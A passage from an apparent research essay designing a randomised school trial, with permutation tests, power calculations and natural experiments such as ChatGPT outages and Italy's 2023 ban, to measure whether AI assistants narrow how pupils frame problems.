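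Coders record the frame each letter leads with, and a computer compares the letters' wording after cutting them to equal length. To measure each pupil's personal repertoire, the researchers then give them ten minutes to list every other way they can think of to see one of the problems. In February, each pupil also writes one letter with the assistant or guide available, so the researchers can tell whether assisted work converged in the first place.

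The three tests produce 18,900 letters. If two coders each spend two minutes on every letter, the reading takes 1,260 hours, which is expensive but feasible without using a language model instead. The coders see typed copies with the spelling corrected and don't know the class, the group or the date. They might still recognise phrases that chatbots often use, so at the end they should guess which group each letter came from. If they guess better than chance, the blinding has partly failed.

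Before the first test, the researchers publish the codebook, the main comparison and the formula for it. They should also say what they will do if the planned analysis fails. Kumar and colleagues registered a statistical model for a maths experiment, but about half their recruits failed attention and authenticity checks, probably because many were bots. The model couldn't produce a stable estimate from the remaining data, so they had to use a simpler test.

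### One class, one score

Diversity is a property of a group, so each class gets a single score, which is the share of pairs of pupils who lead with the same frame. A class of 25 has 300 pairs. On average, the share doesn't depend on class size.

Counting pairs instead would raise the same problem as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, because pairs that share a person aren't independent. Two hundred people form 19,900 pairs, but one pupil who switches from buses to medicine can change 199 of them. Even the 200 people aren't independent if they come from eight classes, because classmates share a teacher and a playground.

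Suppose a small trial has eight classes. In the four with a shared assistant, 33%, 30%, 27% and 26% of pairs match, an average of 29%. In the four without, the scores are 28%, 25%, 22% and 19%, an average of 23.5%. The researcher can use a permutation test to check whether the 5.5-point gap could be due to chance. If the assistant had no effect, each class would have had the same score in either group, and any four of the eight could equally well have been the ones with the assistant. There are 70 ways to choose those four. In four of them, including the real one, the chosen classes average at least 29%, and in another four they average 23.5% or less. A gap at least this large, in either direction, therefore occurs in 8 of the 70 arrangements, so p is 0.11.

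Each group also contains 1,200 pairs of classmates. A researcher who treated these pairs as independent would get a p-value of about 0.002 from the same letters.

With three classes in each group, there are only 20 ways to arrange the classes, so even the most extreme result gives a p-value of 0.10, however many pupils each class has. Kumar and colleagues shuffled individual essays in their writing experiment. That is reasonable when researchers assign people individually, but in a school trial that assigns whole classes, it would ignore what classmates have in common.

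To calculate a confidence interval, the researcher resamples whole classes. She draws classes at random from each group, putting each one back before drawing the next, until she has as many as the group originally had. Some classes may be drawn more than once and others not at all. She then calculates the gap between the two groups and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those gaps is the confidence interval, which tends to be too narrow when there are only a few classes.

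Classmates can also become more alike by talking to each other, so it's worth comparing pupils from different classes too. If each class settles on its own favourite frame, matches become more common only within classes. If pupils from classes that have never met become more alike, and more so in the assistant group than in the others, the assistant is the likely reason.

### How many classes?

A standard formula gives the number of classes each group needs:

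n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest increase worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of class scores within a group. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. If δ and s are both 5 percentage points, n is 15.7, which rounds up to 16 classes. The value of s is a guess that a pilot study would have to replace.

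The trial's three main comparisons are between the shared assistant and each of the other groups. Keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39, and n to 21 classes per group. The four groups therefore need 84 classes with 2,100 pupils, about twice as many pupils as in the Turkish school trial. Comparing one assistant with several would probably require more classes, since the difference is likely to be smaller.

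Larger classes wouldn't help much. Suppose 16 of the 25 units of variance (5²) are real differences between classes, and the other 9 are chance variation in what the 25 pupils in each class wrote. Doubling the class size roughly halves the 9 and leaves the 16 unchanged. The formula then gives 13 classes per group instead of 16, but that means 650 pupils per group instead of 400.

The September test is more useful. If classes' September and March scores correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the September scores removes a quarter of the variance and reduces the number of classes needed from 16 to 12. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) made a similar adjustment by measuring how varied people's story outlines were before they had AI, but treated it only as a rough check because similarity between outlines may not be comparable with similarity between finished stories.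 This is less of a concern here because the pupils write the same kind of letter each time.

Low use of the assistant would be the biggest problem for the study. If only users pick up its frames, the increase in matching is proportional to the square of the share of pupils who use it, and the number of classes needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of that share. If 70% of pupils use the assistant instead of all of them, an increase of 5 points shrinks to 2.45, and each group needs about 65 classes instead of 16.

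### Refusals, secret use and other problems

The no-assistant group may be the hardest to fill. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which software developers submitted their own tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for each one. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay probably contributed, since METR had cut it from $150 an hour to $50. METR expects more refusals if each person has to use AI for everything or for nothing, as the school trial requires.

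The trial would miss the people most likely to have changed if the keenest users declined to take part. Recruiting schools rather than individuals would reduce this risk, and the researchers could promise the no-assistant classes free access after the June test. If too few schools still agreed, the researchers could drop the no-assistant group and compare one shared assistant with several. This would show whether sharing an assistant affects students' concepts, but not whether using one does.

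Some pupils without an assistant will use a chatbot on their phones, and they may lie if asked directly. A list question lets researchers estimate how many do so without asking any pupil to admit it. Half the pupils see four harmless habits and say only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus "used a chatbot for homework last week". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% used one. Suppose 80% of pupils in the assistant classes use theirs, and 40% of the no-assistant pupils use something similar. The gap between the groups is then 0.8² − 0.4² = 48% of what it would be if everyone kept to the rules. A finding of no difference would therefore be weak evidence against narrowing unless the researchers had measured actual use in both groups.

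Pupils can also pick up an assistant's ideas without using it. Taking one class per school limits this spillover, but it is also worth measuring, because Sourati expects AI to make non-users more alike too. Researchers could add some schools where half the classes have the assistant and some where none do. If pupils without the assistant are more alike in the mixed schools than in the schools without it, its frames have probably spread. No trial can remove the influence AI has already had, since all of these pupils read websites that AI partly wrote, so the trial measures what further use adds.

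People drop out of long studies, and the rate may differ between those with an assistant and those without. *Generative AI at Work* (2023) reports that customer-support agents with an AI assistant were 8.6 percentage points less likely to leave their job in a given month, though the firm may have given it to people it expected to stay. If the pupils who think least like their classmates leave, the remaining class will be more alike even though nobody in it has changed their mind. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the September scores without the pupils who later left. If the assistant classes already look narrower in the recalculated scores, drop-out explains part of the result.

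The assistant may change during the study. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) points out that findings about one system don't carry over to the next, so every new model needs new data from people. The researchers could run a fixed model on their own computers, but it would soon be out of date, and pupils might switch to a better one. The researchers would learn more by letting the product change, sending it the same hundred questions every week and recording which frames it offers. Changes in its answers could then help explain changes in the pupils.

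### What each result would mean

| Result | What the trial finds, compared with no assistant | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Neither assisted nor unaided letters use fewer frames, and the intervals rule out a five-point rise | Six months with this assistant doesn't narrow these pupils' frames enough to matter |
| Assisted output only | Letters converge in February, when the assistant is at hand, but not in March | The assistant shapes what people hand in, not how they see a new problem alone |
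| Wording only | Unaided letters share more phrases but spread over as many frames | People pick up a style |
| Lasting narrowing | Unaided letters on new problems use fewer frames in March and still do in June | The claim is right for this assistant and these pupils |
| Narrowing under one shared assistant only | Frames narrow with one assistant, but not with several or with the human guide | The shared default is the problem, and more varied assistants would help |
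| Widening | Unaided letters spread over more frames | Pupils keep new ways of seeing a problem, and different pupils keep different ones |

The trial could also show that the human guide narrows frames as much as the assistant does. AI would then matter mainly because it reaches more people on more subjects than any human guide.

If narrowing lasts, the pupils' lists of alternatives show how serious it is. Pupils who start with the medical frame but can name buses and pensions when asked haven't lost much, and a teacher could bring those other frames back with one question. The narrowing is more serious for pupils who can't name any alternative, because what they have lost is harder to replace.

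Sustained use could also widen people's concepts. In Kumar and colleagues' maths experiment, people who had practised with an AI tutor later solved about 59% of problems without it, compared with 42% for people who had practised without help. This was a gain in ability, not diversity, and the test came only a minute or so after the lessons, but it shows that practising with an assistant can improve how well people then work without it.

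### Encouragement and gradual roll-outs

A trial like this needs more than a year and might never recruit enough schools. A less demanding alternative is an encouragement design, in which researchers let everyone choose whether to use an assistant but offer a random half of the groups a free subscription or some training. Encouragement changes use only a little, however. If it raises regular use from 50% to 70%, the difference between the squares of those rates is 0.24, so an effect that would be 5 points under full use becomes 1.2 points. With the same assumptions as before, the study needs about 270 classes in each arm.

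Employers often introduce an assistant to one team at a time, which lets researchers compare teams that have it with teams that don't yet. *Generative AI at Work* studies such a roll-out among customer-support agents. After agents got the assistant, the average similarity between the least and most skilled agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, with most of the change among the less skilled. Agents wrote those messages with suggestions on the screen, so the rise shows convergence in assisted writing. To test whether it carries over to unassisted writing, researchers would need the messages agents write when the system is down.

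Roll-outs have two weaknesses. Managers may choose which team goes first, perhaps a struggling one. And once every team has the assistant, the latest team to start can be compared only with earlier adopters. If the earlier adopters' ideas are still narrowing, the latest team may appear unaffected.

### Outages and Italy's ban

An outage removes the assistant from all its users at once, at a time they didn't choose. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day over the previous five trading days. Trading by small investors fell by 5.6% during outages. Judging by unusual trading volume, their opinions about each share also seemed to diverge. One common factor explained 17.0% of the variation in share prices at ordinary times and 11.4% during outages. The paper concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs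 more alike.

It may well do so, but He had no access to anyone's prompts or trading accounts, and prices might also move together less because fewer small investors were trading. Singapore Management University describes a similar study, in which trading volume fell about 10% during ChatGPT outages. Those researchers checked news reports to make sure no other service had failed at the same times. In either case, an outage lasting minutes or hours mostly shows what people do with ChatGPT that they don't do without it. If opinions spread out again as soon as ChatGPT fails, that part of the convergence wasn't carryover from earlier use.

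Italy lost ChatGPT for longer, when its data protection authority blocked the service for four weeks in April 2023 over privacy concerns. Several research teams compared Italians with their neighbours using a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if the share of matching pairs fell from 25% to 22% in Italy during the ban and rose from 24% to 25% in France, the estimated effect of losing ChatGPT would be Italy's change minus France's, or −3 − 1 = −4 percentage points.

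Studies of programmers on GitHub show how much the result can depend on the analysis. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported a large fall in output in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They replaced that version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more users and reports a different result. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed people for longer and reported a third result.

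| Study | GitHub users | Period | Effect of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 professionals | Days around the ban | Output fell by about 50% for two working days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | Over 36,000 | Four working days on each side | Less experienced users produced more; experienced users showed no overall change |
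| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | 16 weeks | Output fell by 6.4% |

These results don't strictly contradict one another, because the studies used different people, periods and measures of output. But a researcher who chose among them after seeing the data could have reported almost any result, which is the best argument for registering the analysis in advance. Italians could also get around the ban by using a virtual private network to appear to be abroad, and GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard remained available. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and think they made little difference.

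Other teams have used the ban to study different outcomes. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9%. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) examined how many reviews people posted. All of these studies measured amounts or performance, but the same code and reviews could show whether Italians' work became more varied during the ban.

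Such a study would include many Italians but only one country with a ban. A permutation test would treat each other country in turn as if it had imposed the ban and count how often a gap as large appears. The lowest possible p-value is 0.25 with Italy and three neighbours, and 0.05 with 20 countries. The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, too early for most people to have formed lasting habits.

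### Archives and panels

No one can go back and collect more writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so old archives are valuable. Burtch could compare programs from before and after the release because Kaggle makes them public with dates and user names. To stop prolific contestants from dominating a contest, he counted only each person's last program before the deadline. He also checked that the share of contestants who publish their work hadn't changed in a way that would explain the results.

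That last check matters because chatbots change who writes in public. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a study of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The study compared it with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT, and with forums for advanced mathematics. After ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to the comparison sites, and the drop reached 25% by June 2023. If people with ordinary questions now ask ChatGPT while people with unusual ones still post, the archive will look more diverse even though nobody's thinking has changed.

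A panel avoids this by questioning the same people year after year. Ideally, researchers would have asked its members an open question before 2022, such as "What is the biggest problem where you live, and what causes it?", and would still be asking it. They could then see whether people who took up AI increasingly named the same causes while others didn't. But people choose whether to use AI, so something else, such as a new job, could explain both the AI use and the change of view. In panels that moved online, some members may also now paste the question into a chatbot, so interviewers would have to ask at least some of them face to face.

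### What AI companies could release

Companies hold the records that these studies lack, but publishing conversations would expose users. Data on diversity are unusually easy to share safely, because an effective number can be calculated from just the count of people in each category. A company could apply an independent codebook to conversations about a topic such as a lonely parent, count each user once, and publish each month how many answers led with each frame, without showing any conversations to outsiders.

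Adding random noise to the counts would make it even harder to tell whether any one person was among them. With true counts of 7,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000, the effective number of frames (in the Simpson form) is 1.92, and errors of up to 20 in each count keep it between 1.90 and 1.95. Rare frames are harder to report because a company would want to withhold any that only a few people used, and those may be the most likely to disappear. The company could publish their combined share instead.

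Some useful releases would involve no user data. Companies could keep old versions of their models available, so that researchers could put the same questions to each one. They could also publish the dates on which different countries or schools got a new version. OpenAI already posts reports of ChatGPT's outages, which He used to find the 21.

Companies could run part of the trial themselves. They could give randomly chosen towns an assistant that offers several ways to frame a problem before giving advice, keep the ordinary version in the others, and publish only the totals for each town.

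The first message of a conversation is the part of a company's records closest to unaided thinking, because the user writes it before seeing an answer. A company could compare how new and long-standing users first describe the same problem, and check whether the descriptions of people who joined at the same time grow more alike over the years. But even first messages aren't a clean measure of how people think, because users learn which wording gets more useful answers. For example, a woman may learn to type "my father is depressed" instead of "my father misses the bus", even if she is still thinking about the bus.
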